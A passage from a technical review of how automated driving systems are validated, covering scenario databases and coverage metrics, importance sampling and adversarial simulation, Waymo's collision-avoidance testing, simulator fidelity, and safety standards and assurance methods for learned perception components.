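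The number of entries is a poor basis for comparing databases. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) extracted more than 200,000 scenarios from the HighD dataset by treating each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car. HighD consists of drone recordings from just six places on German motorways, and more than 40% of the scenarios involve only following another vehicle that is cruising in its lane. The count also depends on definitions. HighD contains 2,992 cut-ins, but only 362 if the other vehicle must be close and clearly slower, as in de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024).

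Two European research projects are trying to link the databases. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains that most databases cover one region or country and have their own structure and format. The SUNRISE project therefore developed a common access point through which users can search several of them, and a new database needs only an interface to join. SYNERGIES, which continues this work, is adding measures of coverage and a record of each search, so that an authority can later reconstruct how a developer chose its tests.

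This seems the right way to pool rare scenarios, since a Dutch database will contain few mountain passes. It does not by itself make the entries comparable, because "cut-in" can still have different definitions in two databases. Op den Camp and de Gelder work for TNO, which runs StreetWise, and SYNERGIES funded their paper, so the paper is more useful as an account of the plan than as a test of whether it works.

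### Measuring coverage

Coverage is a fraction, and the main difficulty is establishing its denominator. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Nobody can calculate this, because no complete list of them exists. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires only that the tests cover all essential scenarios in the original design.

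In 2015, researchers at the University of York said that a coverage metric should give a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. De Gelder and colleagues start from this requirement. It rules out counting kilometres, which have no upper limit, or failures found, whose total is unknown. It also limits the metric to what someone has already listed.

They separate two questions. One is whether the collected scenarios cover the operational design domain. To answer it, they label scenarios with tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle changing lane to the left", and count how many scenarios of each category have each tag:

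coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N is the number of examples of one combination of tag and category, and n is the number required. A combination with 12 examples counts fully if n is 10, but for only 12% if n is 100.

The HighD experiment had 10 categories and 18 tags, which made 180 combinations. Every combination had at least 10 examples, so coverage was 100% when the number of examples required per combination, n, was 10. Coverage was lower with n = 100 because some combinations were rare. For instance, only 12 scenarios had the car changing lanes with a vehicle behind it while another vehicle moved to the right.

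None of the 18 tags concerns weather or light, and the only vehicle types are "car" and "truck". The 100% figure therefore does not measure coverage of low sun or polished tank trailers. De Gelder and colleagues intended the experiment as an illustration and expect real applications to need many more tags.

The other measure is the share of recorded time that the scenario categories cover. In the experiment, this was about 75%. In the remaining time, there was no other vehicle around or none that fitted a category. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100% without any new data. Very broad categories have the same effect, since "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" together always cover all of the recorded time.

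A third measure is the percentage of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. It was 100% for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but dropped substantially when it included vehicles in adjacent lanes or behind the car. Such metrics are most useful for finding gaps in the catalogue, as this one did. Only one of the ten categories includes a main vehicle that may stay behind the car throughout.

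De Gelder and colleagues leave the question of how much coverage is enough to future work. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) want the assessor to check that the tests cover the domain "sufficiently", but they also give no threshold. They propose multiplying each scenario's frequency by the chance of a crash and its consequences, then adding up the results to get the risk across the domain. This total is a better basis for a decision than a coverage percentage, but it also leaves out scenarios that nobody has entered in the database.

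Shinde and colleagues, at the truck developer Torc, start from what the vehicle must be able to do. They list 21 behaviours, of which eight are for motorways, eight for cities and five for freight depots. Examples are changing lane, turning left across oncoming traffic and aligning with a loading bay. Combining each behaviour with settings for the six layers produces families of scenarios with pass and fail criteria. With only five settings per layer, there would be 21 × 5⁶ families, or about 328,000.

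This list helps developers see, for example, that they have tested lane changes in rain but never at night. But it includes responding to an emergency vehicle only under motorways, not under cities, so a robotaxi could be tested on all eight city behaviours without being tested on how it responds to an ambulance. Shinde and colleagues describe the list as illustrative and incomplete, and their coverage score for behaviours is still a plan.

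### Categories nobody chose

All these metrics measure coverage of a list, which may be incomplete. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) argues that tags rely heavily on expert knowledge and cannot reveal scenarios that fall outside them. It proposes automatically grouping recorded traffic by similarity and using the groups to check whether the experts' categories are complete.

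This can reveal a type of manoeuvre that the experts forgot. But the computer compares scenarios by numerical features, such as speeds and distances, which people also have to choose. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* notes that the coverage of such methods depends on whether these features are complete.

Coverage is good evidence that a developer has worked through the scenarios it knows, but weak evidence about unknown hazardous ones. A scenario list with known gaps is still better than no list, and a fleet can keep adding to it. Developers can also use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge roughly how often new scenario types will turn up.

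### People react to the car

Most traffic recordings show human drivers among other human drivers. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that how often a car meets a scenario depends on the car itself. For example, an automated car that keeps a long distance from the vehicle ahead leaves more room for others to cut in.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used Waymo's published recordings to compare 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.6 metres in front of human-driven vehicles. Among cut-ins at similar speeds, the medians were 7.5 and 9.3 metres.

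| Gap | In front of Waymo cars | In front of human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 metres | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 metres or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

This difference would distort a failure rate estimated from human traffic. If a car fails only at gaps of 5 to 10 metres, its true failure rate per cut-in would be about 1.6 times the estimate. If it fails only below 5 metres, the estimate would be too high by about the same factor.

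It is less clear whether people deliberately take advantage of Waymo cars. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe intentions, that the recordings come from particular American cities, and that the Waymo cars' driving style may have created the short gaps. The cut-ins may also be less dangerous than the distances suggest. The other car was usually faster, so the gap was closing in only 61 of the 706 cases.

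Developers can replace the human data with recordings from their own fleets. This works well for a car already in service, and is a good reason to share such data. But a newcomer has no fleet, and another company's recordings show how people react to a different car. People may also change their behaviour as they get used to driverless cars, so the distributions would need regular updates.

### Training on the test

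Publishing a scenario catalogue lets outsiders criticise it and small companies use it, but it also lets developers prepare for the exact tests. They can tune a planner until it passes all 1,000 cut-ins on the grid, or add those cut-ins to the training data of a learned component. The car may then do well on the tested cut-ins without improving on those that fall between the grid points.

Training on known hazards is still desirable, because teaching every car to brake for a trailer in low sun would save lives. But scenarios used for training can no longer show how the car copes with situations it has not practised. An assessor can partly solve this by publishing the logical scenario and keeping the concrete values secret until the test. If a car passes 995 of 1,000 published cut-ins but only 930 of 1,000 new ones from the same parameter ranges, the assessor should rely on the second result.

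Knowing what the car was trained on would also help the assessor. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes counting how often each road context appears in the training data of a learned route planner. The count is meant to find situations where the planner lacks experience, but an assessor could also use it to choose tests that are not in the training data. The developer would have to disclose that data, at least to the assessor. New values for existing scenarios also test only the kinds of scenario already in the catalogue. To test other kinds, the assessor needs some withheld scenarios from people who did not help write the catalogue.

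## Simulation and automated search for failures

In a simulator, engineers can test scenarios that aren't in any catalogue, and nobody gets hurt when the car fails. But if simulated traffic behaves like real traffic, a car that crashes once in several million scenes on the road will crash about as rarely in simulation, and nearly all the computing time will go into uneventful driving. Engineers therefore make dangerous scenes more likely in the simulation. They can still calculate a failure rate if they record how much more likely they made each scene, but without that record they get only examples of failures.

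### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means making dangerous scenes more common in the simulation than on the road, then correcting for it afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation, and let f(x) be 1 if the car crashes in that scene and 0 if it does not. After n runs, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

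The fraction p/q is the weight of a run. If the engineers made a scene 5,000 times as common, a crash in it counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a very tight cut-in, and the car crashes in a fifth of those and in no others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 50,000, and 1,000 ordinary runs would most likely show no crash at all. Engineers then make tight cut-ins half of all runs, which is 5,000 times their real frequency, so each crash gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 1,000 runs, they see about 500 tight cut-ins and 100 crashes. The estimated failure rate is (100 × 1/5,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 50,000, which matches the true rate.

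This works only if every scene in which the car could crash has some chance of appearing in the simulation. Suppose the car also crashes whenever it meets an overturned lorry, which happens in another 1 in 10,000 encounters, but the engineers have left overturned lorries out of the simulation. The estimate would stay at 1 in 50,000, although the true rate would be six times as high. More runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

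Long scenes cause a different problem, because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for every decision by every other road user. With eight other cars, each deciding ten times a second for ten seconds, there are 800 ratios. If the engineers change the traffic's behaviour throughout the scene, the weights vary so much that a handful of runs determines the estimate.

### Training the traffic

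Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), kept these products manageable by letting the other cars drive naturally almost all the time, so that nearly every ratio equals 1. At a few critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of these cars makes a dangerous move. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. They deleted uneventful driving from the training data because such a network learns almost nothing from it. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and a network trained without the deletion made no progress.

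On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed about once in 310 runs of 400 metres, compared with once in 6.3 million in natural traffic. Each crash was therefore weighted to count, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. The weighted crash rates matched those from 234 million tests in natural traffic, both in total and for each type of crash.

The table gives the number of tests the team needed for an estimate accurate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

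| Test | In natural traffic | In trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 |

The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, not commercial robotaxi software. It drove on physical tracks among simulated cars and failed in these tests. Because the other cars were virtual, the results concern its behaviour in traffic more than its perception.

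The track results are also harder to check, since nobody can run 25 million ordinary tests on a track. That number implies about one crash per 830,000 tests. Suppose Autoware also had a weakness, unrelated to other cars' moves, that caused a crash in 1 test in 100,000. The true crash rate would be about nine times the estimate, but the trained traffic would not make this crash more common, so 156 tests would have only about a 1 in 640 chance of revealing it. In simulation, a variant of the team's training method did underestimate the crash rate, which the team could see because it had the ordinary result for comparison.

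Feng and colleagues mainly varied the roads and the moving traffic, and suggested adding weather and other conditions later. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) built on the method by applying dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) credits the approach with showing that learned methods can expose failures, and adds a map of the risk around the car to guide the learning.

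### Looking for the likeliest crash

In adaptive stress testing, engineers look for the most probable way for the car to crash. A search program controls disturbances such as a pedestrian's steps or noise in a sensor. It earns a reward when the car crashes and pays a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. In effect, it looks for the sequence of disturbances a₁, a₂, … that ends in a crash and has the highest value of

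Σ log p(aₜ)

where p(aₜ) is the probability of each disturbance given what has happened so far.

Suppose the program finds two crashes at a crossing. In one, a pedestrian steps out, turns back and steps out again. Each of these three moves has a probability of 1 in 100, so the sequence has a probability of 1 in a million. In the other, the pedestrian walks normally but the car loses track of her for a second, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The program ranks the second crash higher, so the engineers know to fix that problem first. The simulated car fails in at least 1 in 10,000 such encounters, but the engineers don't know how much higher the rate is, because there may be thousands of other ways to crash.

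In a preliminary experiment by Feng and colleagues without the penalty, a network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. In one crash, a car cut in from the right, another closed in from the left and a third accelerated from behind, boxing in the car under test. Real drivers hardly ever cooperate like this, so such a crash is weak evidence of a functional insufficiency unless a good driver could have avoided it.

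### Mutated and generated scenarios

Recorded traffic can provide realistic starting points for a search. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to rank recorded segments by predicted risk. Given one hazardous and one harmless segment, it ranks the hazardous one higher about 79% of the time. This is accurate enough to help decide which segments to simulate first, but it does not provide a failure rate.

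In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) started from the software instead. They tested the planner in Apollo, a driving system made by the Chinese company Baidu. The planner's source code lists the situations it distinguishes, such as following a lane or turning right at a traffic light. They found 80 possible transitions between situations and could test 30, which they combined with 32 ways for another car to behave. A genetic algorithm then varied the other car's position, speed and manoeuvre, kept the variants with the most worrying scores, and varied those again.

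Of the 20,635 resulting tests, 520 (2.5%) ended in hazardous behaviour, which the team traced to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. The program was searching for difficult cases, so this percentage is not a failure rate. In at least 407 of the 520, the car did not crash but got stuck, missed its destination or failed to complete an emergency manoeuvre.

In one crash, the car did not reliably detect a stationary vehicle until it was about 20 metres away. It could still have stopped in 6.5 metres, but the planner's comfort component prevented full braking. Another fault involved a 3.8-metre limit on the distance between the centres of neighbouring lanes. Two lanes were 3.88 metres apart, so the planner never prepared the lane change and the car stopped without reporting a reason.

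The team patched four of the causes, and the failures disappeared in later tests, which is good evidence that it had understood them. It tested the open-source Apollo 7.0, not a commercial robotaxi, in a simulator. It did not reproduce the failures on a real vehicle, so some may depend on the simulator. The lane-change fault, for instance, arises from an 8-centimetre mismatch that might not exist on a map of real streets. The braking limit seems more likely to matter on the road.

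Kim and colleagues also compared their method, SafePlanner, with random testing. In nine hours, SafePlanner found ten kinds of fault and random testing found four. In the main study, the tests executed 84% of the functions in the code being tested and 63% of its decisions. These percentages can be calculated because functions and decisions, unlike possible scenarios, can be counted. Such percentages would mean little for a neural network, which runs much the same code for every image.

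Other researchers use language models to write scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) review generators that turn crash reports or descriptions of an operational design domain into driving simulations. Their own generator runs on a laptop. One language model drafts scenarios, a second criticises them, and the first revises them before the simulation starts. The program then requests similar scenarios if the system under test does badly, or something new if it does well.

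The team tested the method on a simulated robot, not a car or a commercial product. The robot had learned to visit numbered tiles in a round room while avoiding stationary obstacles. The team generated 512 layouts, compared them with two sets of 512 random ones, and ran each layout 50 times. The robot completed about 80% of the runs in the random layouts, but it succeeded less often and hit more obstacles in the generated ones. In the worst layout, which had obstacles crowded around the starting point, it collided 89 times in 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of them.

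The comparison probably overstates the language models' advantage. Their layouts usually had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, while the random layouts often had fewer. A random generator that always used the maximum might have done as well. Some of the language models' layouts exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, and failures in those layouts are weak evidence of how the robot performs within its permitted domain. Hodge and colleagues also report that the typical run ended with a higher score in the language models' layouts than in the random ones. They suspect that the program sometimes made difficult layouts easy when revising them. They have not yet reproduced the failures on a physical robot.

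### Reconstructed crashes and a reference driver

Waymo judges simulated crashes by comparing its system with a reference driver, a computer model of an unimpaired person with their eyes on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no human always drives like this, because everybody looks away occasionally.

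Waymo's researchers have reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation, including some from Chandler, Arizona, and run both the reference driver and their own system through such reconstructions. In conflicts that another road user started, the reference driver prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury. This figure shows how demanding the benchmark is, not how well Waymo's system performs. Reconstructed crashes are hard to dismiss as unrealistic, but like other accident records, they are unlikely to include errors that only a computer would make.

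For its collision avoidance tests, Waymo adds scenarios from near-crashes, its own test drives and expert analysis. Before it began driverless service in San Francisco, its test cars there encountered crowds of more than 20 pedestrians 50 times as often as in the Chandler area, so it added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. In each group of related scenarios, the car has to do at least as well as the reference driver model on both collisions and serious injuries. Waymo runs the model with braking, swerving left and swerving right and counts only the best result, which makes the benchmark stricter.

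The software tested was a candidate for Waymo's commercial ride service. Kusano and colleagues do not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so their results do not include a crash rate. Waymo estimates collision rates with simulated deployments, which *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes. In these simulations, engineers run the software through recorded driving and compare the results with human benchmarks.

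Kusano and colleagues concentrate on scenarios that the reference driver model sometimes fails. They argue that both the model and the car would avoid a collision in easier scenarios, so comparing them there would show no difference. This is doubtful for learned components. An attentive person would easily stop for a polished tank trailer, but a car that did not detect it would drive on. The team recognises that an ADS can fail in easy situations and leaves these failures to other methods, such as hazard analysis and simulated deployments. Passing the collision avoidance tests is therefore no evidence that the car handles easy situations safely.

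### Judging the simulator

All these results depend on how closely the simulator matches reality, and approval authorities want evidence of that match. Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo uses the same software to repeat about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a test track. Soft dummies stand in for pedestrians and cyclists, and the car keeps driving itself even if it is about to hit one.

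Waymo checks that the simulator produces at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most scenarios, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, which usually means it brakes later. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator gives a conservative estimate of collisions.

Both criteria could hide errors. Suppose eight scenarios end in a collision in the simulator and six on the track. The simulator meets the first criterion even if only three scenarios end in a collision in both, which means it missed three of the track collisions. Comparing the results scenario by scenario would reveal this. The second criterion is cautious if a pedestrian is standing in the lane. But if a cyclist is about to cross, a car that is further ahead may clear the crossing point before the cyclist arrives, so the simulation may look safer than the track. The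 dummies also limit the check to pedestrians and cyclists, since crashing into another car at speed would be too dangerous.

The team also ran the same software through the whole evaluation about ten times. In 95% of comparisons, the collision score changed by no more than 1.5%. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but its results could still be inaccurate.

Sensor data need a separate check. Most of Waymo's scenarios in these tests use data recorded on a track, which include real sensor noise. For scenes too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those at high speed or with trams, engineers generate the data from a model of each sensor's range, field of view and noise. If a camera model leaves out glare, the simulation will not show that the real camera can miss a trailer in low sun, however many times it is run.

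Simulated road users also have to react plausibly. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company works out what would have happened if its safety driver had not taken over. If the simulated car slows for a pedestrian while the car behind follows its recorded path, the simulation may show a collision even though the following driver would in reality have braked. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of human braking and swerving, calibrated on real collisions and near-collisions. Small errors in this model can change the result. At 15 metres per second, a driver who reacts half a second later travels another 7.5 metres before braking. Waymo considers such models feasible for the short time after a takeover, but finds longer periods of behaviour harder to simulate.

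The simulator has to reproduce the car's computing delays. In simulation, Waymo gives each software module a delay that the module exceeds only 5% of the time on the road. This is cautious for ordinary driving but leaves out the rare longer delays, which might matter most in an emergency.

The accuracy a simulator needs depends on the claim it supports. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which even a crude simulator exposed faults in a robot's navigation. Engineers can examine each suspected fault, so a false alarm only wastes their time. Errors are more serious when engineers use the simulator to estimate a failure rate. In the earlier example, if tight cut-ins are three times as common as the engineers assume, the true failure rate is three times their estimate. The results also apply only to behaviour the simulator models. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the other cars complete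 every lane change in one second, so the results don't show how the tested car responds to a driver who hesitates halfway.

### When the search finds nothing

A failure in simulation means that the car or the simulator has a problem, and engineers can often tell which by repeating the scene on a track. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. If engineers draw 3 million scenes at random from simulated traffic and the car never crashes, they can use the failure-free formula to claim a rate of at most one crash per million scenes of that simulated traffic.

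They cannot make this claim after 3 million runs of a guided search, because the program chose each case based on earlier results. They know only that this program, from these starting points, found no failure. To judge how strong this evidence is, they could plant known faults in the driving software and count how many the program finds. If it finds 18 of 20 and no other faults, that is some evidence that there are no others, at least of a similar kind.

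In either case, the conclusion applies only to situations the simulator can represent. SafePlanner's scenarios contain only one other vehicle, which travels in the same direction as the car under test, so even millions more of them without a failure would provide no evidence about how Apollo responds to a pedestrian.

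## Evidence about learned components

Simulation can show that a trained network fails, but usually not what in its training caused the failure. Developers therefore also need evidence about the learned component, including its requirements, its training data and its performance on new images.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 covers machine learning only in an annex, as guidance. It treats training as a possible source of functional insufficiencies, for instance when the training images omit a condition that occurs on the road. UL 4600 includes machine learning in the safety case. According to UL, the developer has to consider the effects of incorrect, incomplete or biased training data, test data and field reports. For example, people labelling images may overlook a pedestrian in a black coat. If the same people label the training and test images, the network may learn to miss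 him, and the test may then count the miss as correct.

ISO/PAS 8800 is the most detailed of the three. It traces hazardous behaviour to a root cause in how the developer built the AI. UL gives the example of a network that fails to detect a species of animal on the road because the species was missing from the training data, and it was missing because nobody specified that it should be there. More images chosen under the same specification would not help, so the developer has to correct the specification first.

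ISO says the document covers the principles of machine learning but not the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. That makes it less likely to go out of date. But most perception components are deep neural networks, so their developers have to decide for themselves how many images are enough and which measure of confidence to trust.

### From a hazard to nine requirements

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) work through an example of deriving requirements under ISO/PAS 8800. The system in the example lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and a learned component decides whether the car is on one. The hazard is that the component places the car on the motorway when it is on an ordinary road alongside, and the driver accepts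 the offer to drive hands-free.

This is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible. The team's ISO 26262 risk rating for the hazard was so low that no special safety requirements applied. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needed further assessment because it could injure someone and the driver might not be able to prevent it. A company that used the ISO 26262 rating to choose which learned components to examine would have missed this hazard.

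The team started from a single requirement, that the system use diverse sensors to confirm it is within its operational design domain. They refined this into nine requirements.

| Where the requirement comes from | What the component or the car must do |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Lose less than 1% of accuracy with position errors of up to 5 metres, moderate camera noise, or light to moderate rain or fog |
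| Reliability | Classify at least 99% of cases correctly, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Even performance | Keep accuracy within 2% across urban, suburban and rural areas and on wet and dry roads |
| Hazard analysis | Alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds if confidence falls below 0.80 |
| Known weaknesses | Check the sensors every ten minutes, and recalibrate or switch sensors if the position has drifted by more than 10 metres |
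| Support from outside the car | Update the map at least every 24 hours |

Numbers like these make requirements testable and expose gaps. When the position error is between 5 and 10 metres, the component no longer has to be accurate, but the ten-minute check does not yet require a correction. A service road can easily run that close to a motorway. Another requirement, triggered by 3 metres of drift within 30 seconds, covers this range only if the error builds up quickly.

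The reliability requirement sets two very different limits. At five outputs a second, the component produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the other limit allows only one wrong output. Engineers would have to decide whether a "classification" means a single output or a whole stretch of road.

Abbaspour and colleagues then ask developers to compare the measured performance with the acceptance criterion. They suggest a criterion of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The car could meet the criterion only if no more than one false classification in 1,000 led to an undesired event, and developers would need separate evidence for that. The researchers present the list as a proof of concept, so its gaps are weak evidence about ISO/PAS 8800 itself.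 The gaps do suggest that developers should check the requirements against each other before spending money on tests.

For verification, the developer tests the AI system by itself, including the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. For validation, the developer then checks whether the requirements achieve their purpose once the AI is part of the larger system. The developer must also monitor the AI after release and have a procedure ready for unacceptable risks.

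### Data as part of the design

In ISO/PAS 8800, a data set has a lifecycle much like the car's. The developer specifies, designs and collects it, analyses it for safety, verifies and validates it, and maintains it. Abbaspour and colleagues emphasise that each safety requirement must be traceable to the data requirements derived from it, and vice versa. If the network must detect stationary trailers in low sun, an engineer should be able to find the images collected for this purpose, and anyone who later wants to delete those images should be able to find the requirement that depends on them.

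If the requirement is to detect 99% of such trailers, the failure-free formula requires about 300 of them in the test data, all detected, for 95% confidence. If one image in 100,000 from ordinary driving shows a trailer in low sun, a random collection would need about 30 million images. Sending a car out on clear evenings to look for trailers is much cheaper, but the developer then has to weight the results before calculating an overall failure rate, as with importance sampling.

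The 300 trailers also have to be different ones. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 300 images of the same trailer in 15 seconds, and if the network detects it in the first image, it will probably detect it in most of the others.

### AMLAS and a public safety case

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, covers many of the same topics. Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2021 for autonomous systems in general. The developer first defines what the learned component contributes to the safety of the whole system, then sets its requirements, manages the data, trains the model, verifies it and integrates it. For each of the six stages, AMLAS describes the evidence to produce and provides a template for the safety argument. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the people who trained the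 model should not have access to the verification data.

AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 work well together. AMLAS gives more help with writing the argument, while ISO/PAS 8800 connects the component to the other vehicle standards and covers more of the period after release. Developers can't determine from either document whether a data set is complete, because that depends on what they know about the road.

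Companies rarely publish a safety case for a learned component, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2023) presents one in full. SMIRK is a research system that brakes for pedestrians. When its radar detects an object ahead, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second learned component then rejects the detection if the image differs too much from the training data. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS and released the software and the complete argument.

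Two of the requirements limit missed pedestrians. The network may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five images, taken at ten a second, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. The second requirement is more useful, because a car can tolerate an isolated miss much better than half a second of misses. But a network that always missed the same 1% of pedestrians and always detected everyone else would meet both requirements.

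The team tested the network on separate groups, such as distant pedestrians, running pedestrians and children, which is a good way to find weaknesses that an average would hide. They then tested the whole system. All the tests took place in a simulator, on a straight country road in clear daylight. The argument is complete for that road but provides no evidence about glare, crowds or real clothing. Even this simple case needed a long document, which suggests that a city robotaxi would require much more work.

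### Five misses in a row

Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 1% of images, and the car hits someone only if the network misses them in five consecutive images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. If a network that misses a pedestrian in one image also misses them in the other four, the chance is 1 in 100. Missing all five is 100 million times as likely in the second case, although the miss rate per image is the same.

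Most networks will fall between these extremes. If r is the chance that a miss follows another miss, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.01 × r⁴.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of missing all five images |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 90% | 1 in 152 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 100 |

At 20 images a second, five images cover a quarter of a second. The pedestrian's coat, the fog and the angle of the sun barely change in that time, so whatever caused a miss in the first image is usually still present in the next four. Any assumption that the misses are independent therefore needs to be supported by measurement.

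A developer can measure r from recorded sequences if they contain enough misses, or count five-image misses directly. Showing with 95% confidence that five-image misses happen in at most 1 in 1,600 encounters takes about 4,800 separate encounters without one. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 10 billion would take about 30 billion encounters, so a claim of a rate that low always depends on an assumption about correlation.

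Misses also cluster when performance varies between situations. Suppose fog makes up 2% of encounters, and the network misses pedestrians in half of all images in fog and never otherwise. The average miss rate is still 1%. Even if misses in fog are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.02 × 0.5⁵, which is again 1 in 1,600. This kind of clustering is easier to handle, because the developer can measure performance in fog separately.

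### Keeping a record for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for doing this. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. With no other knowledge to start from, the estimated detection rate in a situation is

(detected + 1) / (detected + missed + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards 50% when there is little data. The method also calculates an uncertainty score, 2 / (detected + missed + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as observations accumulate.

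The team trained an object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, and applied the method to the collection's validation images. The results don't show how a commercial robotaxi would perform, because the detector is a research model and the figures include distant and partly hidden people.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
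|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear weather, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

In the first row, the detector found about two people in three, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found fewer than one in four. Herd and colleagues conclude that this situation needs more testing, or that the developer should keep the car out of it. They are right to be cautious about 22 observations, but even these are strong evidence of a weakness. If the observations were independent, a detector with a true rate of 65% would find five or fewer of 22 people only about once in 16,000 tries. Several of the people may have been in the same image, which would weaken the evidence.

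The method then combines the results from each situation into an overall rate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For people, this rate was 65%, the same as the simple total, but its uncertainty score was 21 times as high because some situations had few data and it was uncertain how common each situation is.

When the car is unsure which situation it is in, the method splits each miss between the possible situations. If the car puts the chance of fog at 80%, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear weather. In tests where some evidence was assigned to the wrong situation, the ranking of situations stayed the same at realistic error rates. This is less reassuring for rare situations, where such errors can give the developer a better-looking figure and less reason to question it. By the method's formula, if 1% of the people from clear days were wrongly assigned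 to fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated rate there would double to about 51%, and the uncertainty score would fall from 0.083 to 0.03.

Within each situation, CUBICS treats every detection as interchangeable. It does not model runs of misses, so it accounts only for correlation that comes from differences between situations. It also counts a missed pedestrian nearby the same as one far away. Dividing the situations more finely would help, but most of them would then have almost no data. Herd and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that the overall rate cannot include conditions nobody has thought of.

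### When perception and planning are one network

All these methods need a component whose task engineers can name, such as detecting pedestrians. In an end-to-end driving model, a single network turns camera images directly into a planned path or steering and braking. A vision-language-action model does the same but also processes text, so it can follow a written instruction or describe what it is doing.

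An end-to-end driving model may never produce a list of detected objects, such as pedestrians or trailers, that engineers can compare with the labels in a test set. Without that list, they cannot check a requirement to detect trailers at 150 metres or a requirement that the planner brake for every listed trailer. If the car drives into a trailer, engineers may be unable to determine whether the model failed to detect it or detected it and chose a bad path. The two causes would call for different training data.

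Developers can instead set requirements for the path, for instance that it must end at least 5 metres before a stationary trailer. Such requirements are closer to what matters for safety, and CUBICS could count successes and failures in meeting them for each situation. But they need more elaborate tests. Developers can test a pedestrian detector on recorded images because its output doesn't change what the camera records next. If an end-to-end model brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the later images no longer match the car's position, and the developer needs a simulator to generate realistic new ones.

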